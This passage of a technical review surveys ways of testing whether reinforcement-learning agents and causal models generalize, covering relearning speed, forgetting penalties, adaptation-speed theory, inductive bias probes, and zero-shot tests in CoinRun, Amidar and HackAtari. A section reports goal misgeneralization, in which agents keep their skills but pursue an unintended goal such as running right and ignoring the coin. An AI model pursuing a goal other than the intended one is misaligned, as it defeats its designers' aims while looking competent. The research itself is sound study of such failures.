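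When the experimenter replaced the first four cells of the corridor, the lookup table kept its values for the later cells. In a network, training on the beginning of a task can erase what the network had learned about the end, so a change that was ideal for the table agent can be the worst case for a network.

To prevent the forgetting, Wołczyk and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective,

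E[ D(π*(s) ‖ π(s)) ]

where π* is the original policy, π is the current one, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much their action probabilities differ in state s. E is the average over a set of states. In one version, called behavioral cloning, these are stored states from the original training. With this penalty, the robot completed all four tasks 80% of the time. In another version, called kickstarting, they are the states that the agent currently visits. That failed on the robot tasks, because it also made the agent copy the old policy in the first two tasks, for which the old policy was useless.

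Kickstarting worked best in *NetHack*, a game of exploring randomly generated dungeons. The starting agent had learned by imitating 115 billion steps of play by a handwritten program. The agent scored over 5,000 points, which was then the best result for a neural network, but it rarely left the first level. Ordinary fine-tuning made it worse, and it never recovered. With kickstarting, it scored over 10,000.

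Slow relearning can also mislead, which is the reverse of the error that this report began with. The robot agent could do half of the new task before retraining began, yet it relearned no faster than a new agent. Someone who saw only its ordinary learning curve might conclude that the first training had taught it nothing transferable, but with the penalty it was able to use the ability it already had. Its slow relearning was therefore almost no evidence of overfitting. An experimenter can check for this by starting some test episodes partway through the task, before and during retraining. If the agent does well in those episodes at first and badly later, it has forgotten a skill. Adding a similar penalty is another check, although it can hold an agent back if the old policy was poor.

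### Mapping how large a change an agent can relearn

These comparisons all use a few changes that the researchers happened to choose. *Testing the Plasticity of Reinforcement Learning Based Systems* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2022) instead searches systematically for the largest changes an agent can adapt to. Its tool, AlphaTest, works on environments with adjustable numerical settings, such as the length of a pole that the agent must balance. AlphaTest makes the environment more difficult and retrains the agent for up to half its original training time. The agent counts as having adapted if it gets back to within 20% of its original score in at least two of three attempts.

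Once AlphaTest has found a change that is too large, it repeatedly halves the distance between a success and a failure until it has two similar environments, one on each side of the limit. Many such pairs trace out a frontier, and AlphaTest estimates the share of all settings inside it. It also tests each adapted agent in the original environment and counts the old skill as kept if the agent scores within 5% of its original score.

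The results below are for two environments. In CartPole, the tool varied the pole's length and the friction on the cart. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill, the tool varied gravity and the engine's force.

| Environment | Method | Settings the agent could relearn | Of these, settings where it kept its old skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | PPO | 29% | 95% |
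| CartPole | DQN | 27% | 76% |
| CartPole | SAC | 12% | 86% |
| MountainCar | PPO | 1.0% | 55% |
| MountainCar | DQN | 0.4% | 80% |
| MountainCar | SAC | 0.2% | 82% |

The percentages depend on how wide a range the researchers chose, so they are only comparable within one environment. A single recovery still reveals little, because all three CartPole agents had perfect scores in the original environment, yet each could recover from some changes and not from others. PPO adapted to the widest range in both environments, but in MountainCar it lost its old skill in almost half of the settings it adapted to, replacing one specialized policy with another. *Physical AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes adapting quickly from keeping what one has learned, and treats success without any retraining as a third ability.

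The training settings also affected the outcome. Biagiola and Tonella found that continued training could permanently ruin a PPO agent's performance under the usual limit on how far each update can move the policy, so they lowered the limit. They also let the DQN and SAC agents keep their replay buffers, which may have helped these agents recover faster, as it did for the agents with reset networks.

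AlphaTest measures whether an agent can adapt, not whether its earlier training helped. It compares the agent's score and retraining time with those from its original training, but a new agent might master some of the same settings just as quickly. Training a new agent at each point on the map would show where the old weights speed up learning, where they make no difference, and where they slow it down. If they helped only near the original settings, the agent probably learned something narrow, even if it recovered there in a fraction of its original training time.

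## Cause-and-effect models: when adaptation speed reveals the right structure

How much old weights speed up relearning depends on what the experimenter changes, as well as how large the change is. The clearest theory of this comes from models much simpler than game-playing agents. *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the model with the right causal structure, meaning the one that correctly represents what causes what, adapts fastest to a small change in the world. If this were always true, fast relearning would be good evidence that a model had learned how its environment works. A later analysis, which Bengio co-wrote, found that this is true for only some changes.

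### Two models of rain and umbrellas

Bengio and colleagues use the example of rain (A) and open umbrellas (B). Rain causes people to open umbrellas, but opening an umbrella doesn't cause rain. A model can describe how often the two occur together in either of two ways:

P(A, B) = P(A) P(B | A)

P(A, B) = P(B) P(A | B)

The causal model stores how often it rains, P(A), and how often umbrellas are open in each kind of weather, P(B | A). The reversed model stores how often umbrellas are open, P(B), and how often it is raining when they are open or closed, P(A | B). With enough data, both models make the same predictions, so held-out data from the same source can't show which one has the direction right.

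Suppose the climate becomes wetter, but people use their umbrellas as before. With invented numbers, the stored probabilities change as follows.

| Model | Stored probability | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Rain | 20% | 60% |
| Causal | Umbrella open, if raining | 90% | 90% |
| Causal | Umbrella open, if dry | 10% | 10% |
| Reversed | Umbrella open | 26% | 58% |
| Reversed | Raining, if umbrella open | 69% | 93% |
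| Reversed | Raining, if umbrella closed | 3% | 14% |

When P(A) changes, the causal model has to relearn only P(A), while the reversed model has to relearn both P(B) and P(A | B). If A and B each have N categories, P(A) and P(B) each take N − 1 numbers, because the probabilities must add up to 1. P(A | B) takes N − 1 numbers for each of the N values of B. The causal model therefore has N − 1 numbers to relearn, and the reversed model has N(N − 1) + (N − 1) = N² − 1. With two categories, that is 1 against 3, and with ten, it is 9 against 99.

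Bengio and colleagues also proved that if the causal model's P(B | A) was correct before the change, its average gradient on the new data is zero, because that part of the model still fits. They argue that the number of examples a model needs grows roughly in line with the number of parameters it must relearn.

They tested this with ten categories in 10,000 runs, each with a different change to P(A). The causal model adapted faster, and the gap was widest during the first 10 to 20 examples. With more data, the two models performed equally well, so comparing them only at the end would have shown no difference. In the Atari game *HERO*, by contrast, the regularized agents' advantage appeared only late in retraining.

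### Adaptation speed as a training signal

Bengio and colleagues then used this difference to find the causal direction automatically. Their program holds a number γ, which it converts into a belief between 0 and 1 that A causes B:

σ(γ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−γ))

In each episode, the data change and both models train on a short run of new examples. Before a model learns from an example, the program records the probability that the model gave it. The product of these probabilities is the model's score for the episode, L. A model that adapts sooner gives higher probabilities to the later examples and so gets a higher score. The program adjusts γ to reduce

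R = −log[σ(γ) L(A→B) + (1 − σ(γ)) L(B→A)]

This is the meta-transfer objective. Its gradient with respect to γ is

σ(γ) − σ(γ + Δ), where Δ = log L(A→B) − log L(B→A)

The second term, σ(γ + Δ), is the belief that Bayes' rule would give after the episode. If the initial belief σ(γ) is 0.5 and the causal model outperforms the other by Δ = 2 in an episode, the second term is 0.88. The gradient is then −0.38, so the update raises γ. Small differences in speed add up over many episodes. With either 10 or 100 categories, the belief in the correct direction rose from 0.5 to nearly 1 within 500 episodes.

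The method also worked when the program couldn't observe the true variables directly. In a small experiment, the researchers mixed A and B by rotating them through an unknown angle. By favoring fast adaptation, the program learned a rotation that separated them again.

The main two-variable experiments, however, always changed the distribution of the cause. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the causal model's advantage would have been smaller if P(B | A) had changed instead.

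### Speed as a distance between weights

Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, found a gap in the argument from counting parameters. The usual guarantees for stochastic gradient descent, the method that updates the weights after each example, typically don't depend on how many parameters have to change. They do depend on how far the parameters have to move. One standard guarantee is

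E[D(p* ‖ p_θ̄)] ≤ (‖θ₀ − θ*‖² ÷ c + cB²) ÷ (2√T)

- D(p* ‖ p_θ̄) is the model's remaining error, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution p* and the model's predictions. E is the average over random draws of training examples.
- T is the number of updates, and θ̄ is the average of the parameters over those updates.
- θ₀ is the parameters at the start of relearning, and θ* is the nearest set of parameters that fits the new distribution exactly.
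- c sets the learning rate, which is c ÷ √T.
- B is a limit on the size of any single gradient. It equals 2 for both models here.

The only term that differs between the causal and reversed models is the squared distance ‖θ₀ − θ*‖². With the best choice of c, the right-hand side becomes B‖θ₀ − θ*‖ ÷ √T, so the number of updates that guarantees a given accuracy grows in proportion to the squared distance. This bound is an upper limit on the error, so a model may learn faster than the bound implies. Le Priol and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, in which models that started farther from the solution tended to have larger errors after 100 updates.

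They proved that when the cause changes, the reversed model's squared distance is at least N times the causal model's. The parameters here are scores, which the model exponentiates and rescales to get probabilities. Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, so it adds scores. Any change in the scores for A must therefore be repeated in full in the reversed model's scores for P(A | B), once for each of the N values of B. The reversed model also has to adjust P(B).

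The outcome is different when the effect changes. Suppose people start opening umbrellas at random, whatever the weather. The causal model's P(A) is still right, but every row of P(B | A) is wrong. The reversed model has to change all its parameters, but they may start closer to the correct values. Applying the formulas to the invented rain example gives these squared distances.

| Change | Causal model | Reversed model |
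|---|---|---|
| Chance of rain rises from 20% to 60% | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| Umbrellas are open 50% of the time in any weather | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Umbrellas are open 10% of the time in any weather | 9.7 | 5.5 |

In the last row, the reversed model starts much closer to the solution, although it has more numbers to relearn and the wrong account of what causes what. Le Priol and colleagues give a general rule for such changes. The causal model's squared distance minus the reversed model's equals

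(N − 1)(‖s* − m‖² − R²)

where s* is the scores of the new P(B), and the point m and radius R depend only on the original distribution. The causal model has the advantage if s* falls within distance R of m, and the reversed model has it otherwise. In the rain example, the causal model starts closer if the new share of open umbrellas is between about 39% and 93%.

The reversed model also adapted faster in some experiments. Le Priol and colleagues drew 100 distributions at random, with 20 categories per variable, and tuned the learning rate separately for each model. When they changed the cause, the causal model adapted much faster. When they changed the effect, the reversed model was faster, though by a smaller margin. When they averaged five changes of each kind, the causal model was still faster, so the method of Bengio and colleagues could still work if both kinds of change occur about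 equally often. But with a different way of drawing the distributions, in which each cause usually leads to only a few effects, the models' errors were about ten times as large after a change to the effect as after a change to the cause. These larger errors dominated the average, and neither model had a clear advantage.

Counting parameters also gave the wrong prediction when the researchers changed P(B | A) for just one value of A. The causal model then had about N numbers to relearn and the reversed model about N², which suggested a large advantage for the causal model. But the distances were similar, and the causal model had little or no advantage.

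In all these experiments, the causal and reversed models made identical predictions before relearning, so a zero-shot test could not have distinguished them, but their learning curves did. However, the same structure can look good or bad depending on the change.

### Models with more variables

*Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) added a third variable that influences both cause and effect, such as gender in loan data. When only this variable changed, the causal and reversed models adapted equally fast. When the cause changed, the causal model again started closer by a factor of at least N. When the effect changed, either model could do better.

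With 10 or 20 variables, a model can have many structures besides the right one and its reverse. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) compared networks that used different inputs to predict each variable. The causal networks used only that variable's direct causes. Other structured networks used its direct effects, or both causes and effects, while unstructured networks used every other variable. After a change to one variable, all the structured networks adapted considerably faster than the unstructured ones, but the causal networks were only slightly faster than the other structured ones. Using few inputs thus seems to have contributed more to the speed than getting the causal direction right.

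Two other measurements distinguished the causal networks more clearly. Retraining mostly changed the causal networks' weights in the part that dealt with the changed variable, while in the unstructured networks it also changed many parts that had been correct. Before any retraining, only the causal networks reliably predicted the causes of the changed variable. Networks that used both causes and effects had the best average scores, but they could fail badly on these variables because they relied on an effect that no longer depended on its cause.

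### What the theory means for trained agents

An agent's relearning speed is best understood as a rough measure of how close its old weights are to a solution for the modified environment. That distance reflects the structure of what the agent learned only when the environment changes in certain ways. For example, the lookup table in the corridor had no general structure but relearned quickly when most of its entries were still correct.

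The proofs don't apply directly to agents. They assume a convex problem, in which every downhill path leads to the best solution, and fresh examples that don't depend on the model's behavior. Neural-network agents meet neither condition. Previously learned behavior or inactive units can also change how fast an agent relearns, regardless of how close it is to a solution.

Bengio and Le Priol compared two models that fitted the original data equally well, so only their structure could explain a difference in adaptation speed. Adapting faster than a model trained from scratch would not show that either had the right structure, because after a small enough change both would start closer to the new solution than most random weights do.

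An experimenter who knows how an environment works can use the theory to choose what to change. If an agent recovers quickly after several changes to different parts of the environment, its speed is less likely to come from a chance match between one change and its old weights. This still tests structure only indirectly. Another approach is to give the model a few new examples and examine how it extrapolates from them.

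### The inductive bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this kind, the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favor some answers over others when the data allow many. Someone who knows Newton's laws and someone who has memorized orbits might both predict where a planet will be next week, but they would probably generalize differently from a few measurements of some other physical quantity.

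To run the probe, the experimenter first specifies the state, meaning the facts that should determine the answer. In the board game *Othello*, the state is the current position of the pieces. The experimenter then creates many small datasets in which the labels depend only on the state, and fine-tunes a separate copy of the network on each. In the *Othello* test, each dataset had 100 examples, and every board received a label of 0 or 1 at random. There is no correct label for a board outside the dataset, so the probe doesn't measure accuracy. It measures two other things across 100 datasets:

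- whether the network gives the same prediction for different sequences of moves that lead to the same board
- whether it tends to give different predictions for different boards

Both scores run from 0, for an uninformative network, to 1, for a perfect one. Both are needed because a network that always gave the same answer would do perfectly on the first and fail the second. Neither score measures how fast the network learns.

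### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In their main test, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. The model had 109 million parameters, and its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction.

In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 small datasets whose labels were simple functions of this state, then compared the fine-tuned network with an oracle, a model given the true state as input. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and its predictions often differed between orbits in nearly the same state.

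They also fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet. In one test it received the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits of our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that matches a set of predictions, to find the law that best described its output. The true law is

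F ∝ m₁m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. With the oracle's predictions, the same search found the correct law all five times, so the examples contained enough information to recover it.

The orbit network had not overfitted in the narrow sense, because it predicted new solar systems very well. But what it had learned did not transfer to a closely related question about the same orbits. A model can therefore perform well on held-out environments even when what it has learned is tied to the training task.

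### Probe scores and success after fine-tuning

The *Othello* results are the most relevant to retraining. Vafa and colleagues trained several types of network to predict the next move, and over 99% of their top predictions were legal. They then fine-tuned the networks on three new questions about the board, such as which color had more pieces, and compared them with networks that started from random weights. These are the results for the transformer.

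| Measure | Random initial weights | Trained on *Othello* |
|---|---|---|
| Probe: same prediction for the same board | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| Probe: different predictions for different boards | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Accuracy: which color has more pieces | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Accuracy: which half of the board has more black pieces | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Accuracy: which color has more edge pieces | 96.7% | 99.6% |

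Training on *Othello* greatly improved the transformer's accuracy after fine-tuning but did not improve its probe scores, one of which fell. The probe scores suggest that the network had learned something narrower than the full board, though the accuracies alone could be taken as evidence that it had learned to represent the board and used that for new tasks. The networks were more likely to treat two different boards alike if the boards allowed the same legal moves. A network fine-tuned to reconstruct the whole board often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. It had learned enough about the board for its training task, and this also helped with related questions.

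Vafa and colleagues nevertheless report that networks with better probe scores do better after fine-tuning. They divided the first probe score by one minus the second and found that this ratio had correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 with performance on the three questions. They give these figures without signs. When recalculated from the published scores of all ten networks, five trained on *Othello* and five not, the correlations are almost the same size but in the opposite direction, so networks with higher ratios tended to perform worse. The strongest correlations depend heavily on one untrained network, which had a ratio of about 23 and the lowest accuracy on the edge question. These data are therefore poor evidence that the probe predicts success after fine-tuning, and fit better with the view that the probe and fine-tuning performance measure different things.

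The probe is also limited in practice because the experimenter has to propose a state to test for. A low score shows only that the network does not generalize according to that state. The network may follow some other sensible rule that nobody has thought to test.

### Why the orbit network failed, and what later work found

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit network's failure to how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random starting code, so the codes for neighboring positions started out no more alike than those for distant ones. After training on 20 billion tokens, the codes still matched the true positions only roughly, with an R² of about 0.86. Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate the distances it needs to calculate gravity.

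Liu and colleagues gave a new network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to its inputs during training, which kept small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions it received and used linear probes to test which quantities they could read from its internal activity as a weighted sum.

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the orbit |
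|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Given only two positions, the network could not fit a whole orbit and came to represent the force. Given 100, it represented the planet's elliptical orbit, which is how Johannes Kepler had described orbits before Newton explained them. The network given 100 positions also predicted future positions more accurately, so choosing the best predictor would have meant choosing the less Newtonian representation.

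Linear probes show that a network contains information, but not that the network will use it when learning something new. Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive bias probe on their networks, so it is unclear whether the network with the short view would follow Newton's law when generalizing from a few force measurements.

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) found that a network can have a good internal map and still fail to use it when learning. Park trained a transformer on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. Park gave the network only code names for the cities, not their coordinates, yet a recognizable world map appeared in its internal activity. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean and fine-tuned copies of the network on one kind of question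 about them, mixed with earlier data and a few examples of the other kinds.

Fine-tuning on angles also made the network much better at the other kinds of question about the new cities. After fine-tuning on distances, it could use the new cities only in distance questions. Combining distance questions with another kind gave worse results than the better of the two kinds alone. When the fine-tuning data included distances, the positions Park could read from the network for the new cities had errors nearly ten times as large as without them. A network trained on the invented cities from the start placed them as accurately as any others, so their location didn't cause the errors.

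The distance training had apparently stored the new cities outside the shared map. Park doesn't know why, and the networks were small. But a learning curve for distance questions alone would have shown only that the network had learned to answer them. Park found the failure by asking the other six kinds of question about the same cities.

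## Amidar, CoinRun and HackAtari: tests that allow no retraining

Further training changes the agent being tested. An agent may start with a serious fault and lose it early in retraining, so its later scores won't show the fault. A zero-shot test avoids this problem by keeping the weights fixed. But a low zero-shot score can have many causes, so the experimenter has to choose the new environment carefully to identify the cause.

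### One change at a time in Amidar

*Amidar* is an Atari game similar to *Pac-Man*. The player moves along a grid of lines and scores the first time it covers each segment. The game ends when one of five enemies touches the player. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) rebuilt the game so that they could change single elements of it. They trained an improved DQN agent for about 50 million actions, always from the same starting position, then tested it on five kinds of change. For comparison, they also trained a new agent on each kind.

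| Change before the game starts | Score of an agent trained with the change, relative to the original agent in the original game |
|---|---|
| Add one line segment | 94% |
| Put the player in a random position | 90% |
| Fill in one to four segments | 77% |
| Move one enemy up to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |

The original agent did worst when the player started somewhere new or when some segments were already filled in. It mostly stood still and often hadn't covered a single segment when the game ended. In one example, filling in one segment cut its reward to a tenth. Greater difficulty can't explain these drops, because a filled segment leaves the player with less to do, and agents trained with these two changes scored 77% and 90%.

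Because only one element differs, the experimenter also knows what triggered the failure. If the agent fails after a single segment is filled, it depended on the exact pattern of segments. A common alternative is to make the agent take 10 or 20 random actions partway through a game. That changes the player's position, the enemies' positions and the filled segments together, so any of them could cause a drop in performance. Changing random pixels would be less informative, because it tests the agent's visual processing and leaves the game itself unchanged.

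Witty and colleagues also chose starting positions that the agent could not have reached in the original game. Given enough exploration, an agent that uses a lookup table could learn the right action in every reachable state and pass any test limited to those states. Unreachable states expose such an agent because its table has no useful entries for them.

Agents that began each training game with 50 random actions earned almost twice as much reward on the modified games. But training for longer slightly reduced generalization, as in some of the *Freeway* variants.

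Witty and colleagues then retrained the same agents, so the zero-shot results can be compared directly with relearning. They changed how the enemies moved, froze the layers that process the image and retrained the other layers for 25 million steps. The agents that had started games with random actions did better in the zero-shot tests, but not consistently better after retraining. Success after retraining was therefore a poor guide to how well the agents handled small changes without it.

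### The generalization gap in CoinRun

Interventions only test changes that the experimenter has thought of. Another approach is to generate many levels automatically and keep some out of training. Cobbe and colleagues designed the platform game CoinRun for this purpose. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to avoid obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only reward.

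They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply in which almost every game used a new level. Each agent trained for 256 million steps, so an agent with few levels saw each one many thousands of times. They then tested the agents on new levels without fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by a small network with three convolutional layers and by the deeper IMPALA network. The generalization gap is the training score minus the test score.

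| Training levels | Small network: training | Test | Gap | Deeper network: training | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 17.1 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

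With 100 training levels, both networks solved nearly every training level but only two thirds of the new ones. The deeper network overfitted less on every larger training set, so extra capacity did not simply increase memorization. The gap between training and test performance is a poor way to choose an agent on its own. The small network trained on 16,000 levels had a gap of 1.7 points, while the deeper one trained on 2,000 levels had a gap of 6.9 points but solved more new levels.

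The number of levels an agent needs also depends on the game. In a maze game, the deeper network with added memory still had a gap of 11.7 points after training on 16,000 mazes, and the gap disappeared at about 128,000 mazes.

Cobbe and colleagues then kept the training set at 500 levels and tried to reduce the gap. L2 regularization, dropout, batch normalization (which rescales the activity inside the network) and covering random parts of the image with colored rectangles all helped, though dropout helped less than L2 regularization. Adding randomness helped most, either by sometimes replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one or by increasing the bonus for unpredictable choices in the training objective. Both changes make it harder to succeed by repeating a memorized route, and the random opening moves in *Amidar* may have worked for a similar reason.

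A small gap can also mean that the agent has learned almost nothing. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) therefore compared trained agents with random play on the same levels of games from Procgen, a collection that includes a version of CoinRun. In Heist, agents trained for 8 million steps scored 2.9 on new levels, and random play scored 3.2. Training for 25 million steps raised the score on the training levels to 6.9, about twice that of random play, but did not improve the score on new levels. The gap grew because the agents had learned something that worked only on their training levels.

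Test scores also depend on how the tester chooses actions from an agent's policy, which gives each action a probability. The tester can either draw actions at random with those probabilities or always take the most probable one. In Miner, the same agents scored 5.9 on new levels with random draws and 0.6 when they always took the most probable action, while random play scored 1.2. A tester who used only the second method would have concluded that these agents could not generalize. Keshari suggests that an agent that always takes its top choice may keep repeating a failed move, though the experiments did not isolate the cause.

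### A skilled agent with the wrong goal

New levels from the same generator all share the same regularities. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent that has learned to get the coin behaves the same as one that has learned only to run right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) separated these two goals by moving the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin.

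They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one its reward was meant to teach. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent dies, gets stuck or does nothing sensible. The *Amidar* agents that stood still failed in this second way.

The score may not reveal a wrong goal even after the coin has moved, because an agent running right will often hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Its behavior was more informative than its score, because it didn't seek out the coin and kept moving to the right after passing it.

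Langosco and colleagues ran two further tests to identify more precisely which goal their agents had learned. The PPO agents estimated future reward separately from choosing actions. In the first test, this estimate was much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. In the second, the researchers made the wall at the end passable. Agents ran straight through it in all 114 episodes in which they reached it, although the estimate was highest just before the wall. "Move right" therefore describes the agents' behavior better than "reach the wall" does, while their reward estimates fit "reach the wall", which is also the wrong goal.

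In another game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

Fast relearning would not reveal such a goal either. Suppose an agent has learned to run right instead of seeking the coin, and the experimenter moves the coins and trains it further. The agent can already jump over obstacles, and it hits enough coins by accident to get frequent rewards. It only has to learn to turn toward the coin, while a new agent has to learn the whole game, so it would probably learn much faster. Retraining would also have corrected its goal by the end, so the final score would hide the original fault.

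None of these studies timed such retraining, but their results suggest that a small correction can be enough. Langosco and colleagues found that misgeneralization became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. A wrong goal can be harder to correct, though. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes where cheese was always near the top right corner, and the agents kept relying on its location until its position varied over a fairly large area.

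How the experimenter selects training levels also matters. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares random variation with methods that favor levels where the agent falls far short of the best possible score. Favoring those levels made agents more robust to goal misgeneralization, though not in every case.

### Old goals that survive new training

Retraining can also leave an old goal in place. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes. Some agents had one target, such as a red cross. Others trained on one target for 3 million steps and then on a second for another 3 million. The researchers then tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects, placing two objects in each maze and recording which one the agent reached first. Most pairs included objects the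 agent had never trained on.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modeled the probability of choosing object A over object B as

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

These scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit them. Shape usually influenced the choices more than color. After training on a second target, agents still favored features of the first, even when the second target did not have those features.

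Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. In a simplified version, where all features are equally easy to learn, training raises the value of the target's color and shape equally until their sum reaches a fixed level L. If the target's value is v when training begins, each of its two features gains

(L − v) ÷ 2

If L = 4 and all values start at zero, an agent that trains first on a red cross and then on a red ring ends up with these values.

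| Stage | Red | Cross | Ring | Value of a red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on a red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| After training on a red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

If blue has no value, a blue cross is now worth 2 and a blue ring only 1. The agent would pick the cross 73% of the time under the formula for choices, although its latest training was on rings. An agent trained only on red rings would have a value of 2 for rings and none for crosses.

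When the second stage began, the red ring was already worth 2, so the agent had to change the ring's value only half as much as a new agent would. The shared color gave it this head start but also caused it to learn less about rings. If real agents behave this way, the agents that relearn fastest may be those that keep most of their old goal. Brown and Young did not compare learning speeds, so this is still a prediction of the simplified model.

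In their full model, some features can be easier to learn than others, and agents can confuse features. After the researchers fitted it to agents with one target, it also predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that left out the order of training did almost as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences. The researchers used one type of network and ran each training sequence only once.

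### Making the game easier

An agent may do badly after a change only because the new game is harder. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by making many games easier. They did not have the games' source code, so they worked out what each part of the console's memory controlled and overwrote it during play.

The clearest example is *Pong*, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The opponent's paddle follows the height of the ball, so an agent can estimate where the ball is by watching the opponent. In a version called Lazy Enemy, the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. The ball behaves as before, so an agent that watches the ball should still play well.

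PPO agents trained on normal *Pong* scored 16.0 in that game and −12.6 in a modified version called Lazy Enemy, where the lowest possible score is −21. New agents trained on Lazy Enemy scored 18.1, so the modified game can be learned. The drop suggests that the original agents depended on the opponent's paddle. A map of the pixels that most influenced their choices could not have shown this dependence, because it highlighted the ball and both paddles, as it would for an agent that used them properly.

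*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) extended the collection to more than 224 variations of 33 games. Some of the paper's scores follow, with the score in the original game first and the zero-shot score in the variation second.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong*: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
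| *Boxing*: player's figure is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| *Breakout*: paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| *Space Invaders*: shields move three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| *Kangaroo*: no enemies or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| *StarGunner*: flying enemies stay still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

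To compare games with different scales, Blüml and colleagues calculated the performance change

[(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] ÷ |M − R|

where M and M′ are the agent's scores in the original and modified games, and R and R′ are the scores of random play. A value of 0 means no change, and −100% means that the agent has become no better than random play. Subtracting the random scores matters because a modification can change how many points a player gets by luck.

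IMPALA lost more than half its performance on ten of 15 selected variations, one per game. The other agents that learned from pixels did worse. Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of objects and their properties instead of an image. As expected, changing colors hardly affected these agents. The best of them, SCoBots, which choose actions with decision trees, lost less than 30% in nine of the 15 games. But most changes to how a game worked still caused large drops, so the agents had to use the right objects as well as recognize them.

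### People playing the same variations

Blüml and colleagues recruited 128 people (134 elsewhere in the paper) to check that the 15 variations were easier. Each person practiced one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, then played the variation for 15 minutes. People scored higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in *Bank Heist*, where the variation added police cars but raised the reward for a robbery, and clearly worse in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the variation changed the maze.

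The study shows that ordinary players could handle most of the changes, but it did not compare people and agents on equal terms. The people could learn during their 15 minutes with the variation, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. The people also always played the variation last, after more practice. The agents had trained on 200 million frames, or more than 900 hours of play, so they had far more opportunity than the people to adapt to details of the original game.

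A large drop doesn't necessarily mean an agent plays worse than a person, either. In the smaller human test in *HackAtari*, people averaged −13.7 in normal *Pong* and −12.2 in Lazy Enemy. The PPO agents scored −12.6 in Lazy Enemy, which was far below their score in normal *Pong* but about equal to the human score.

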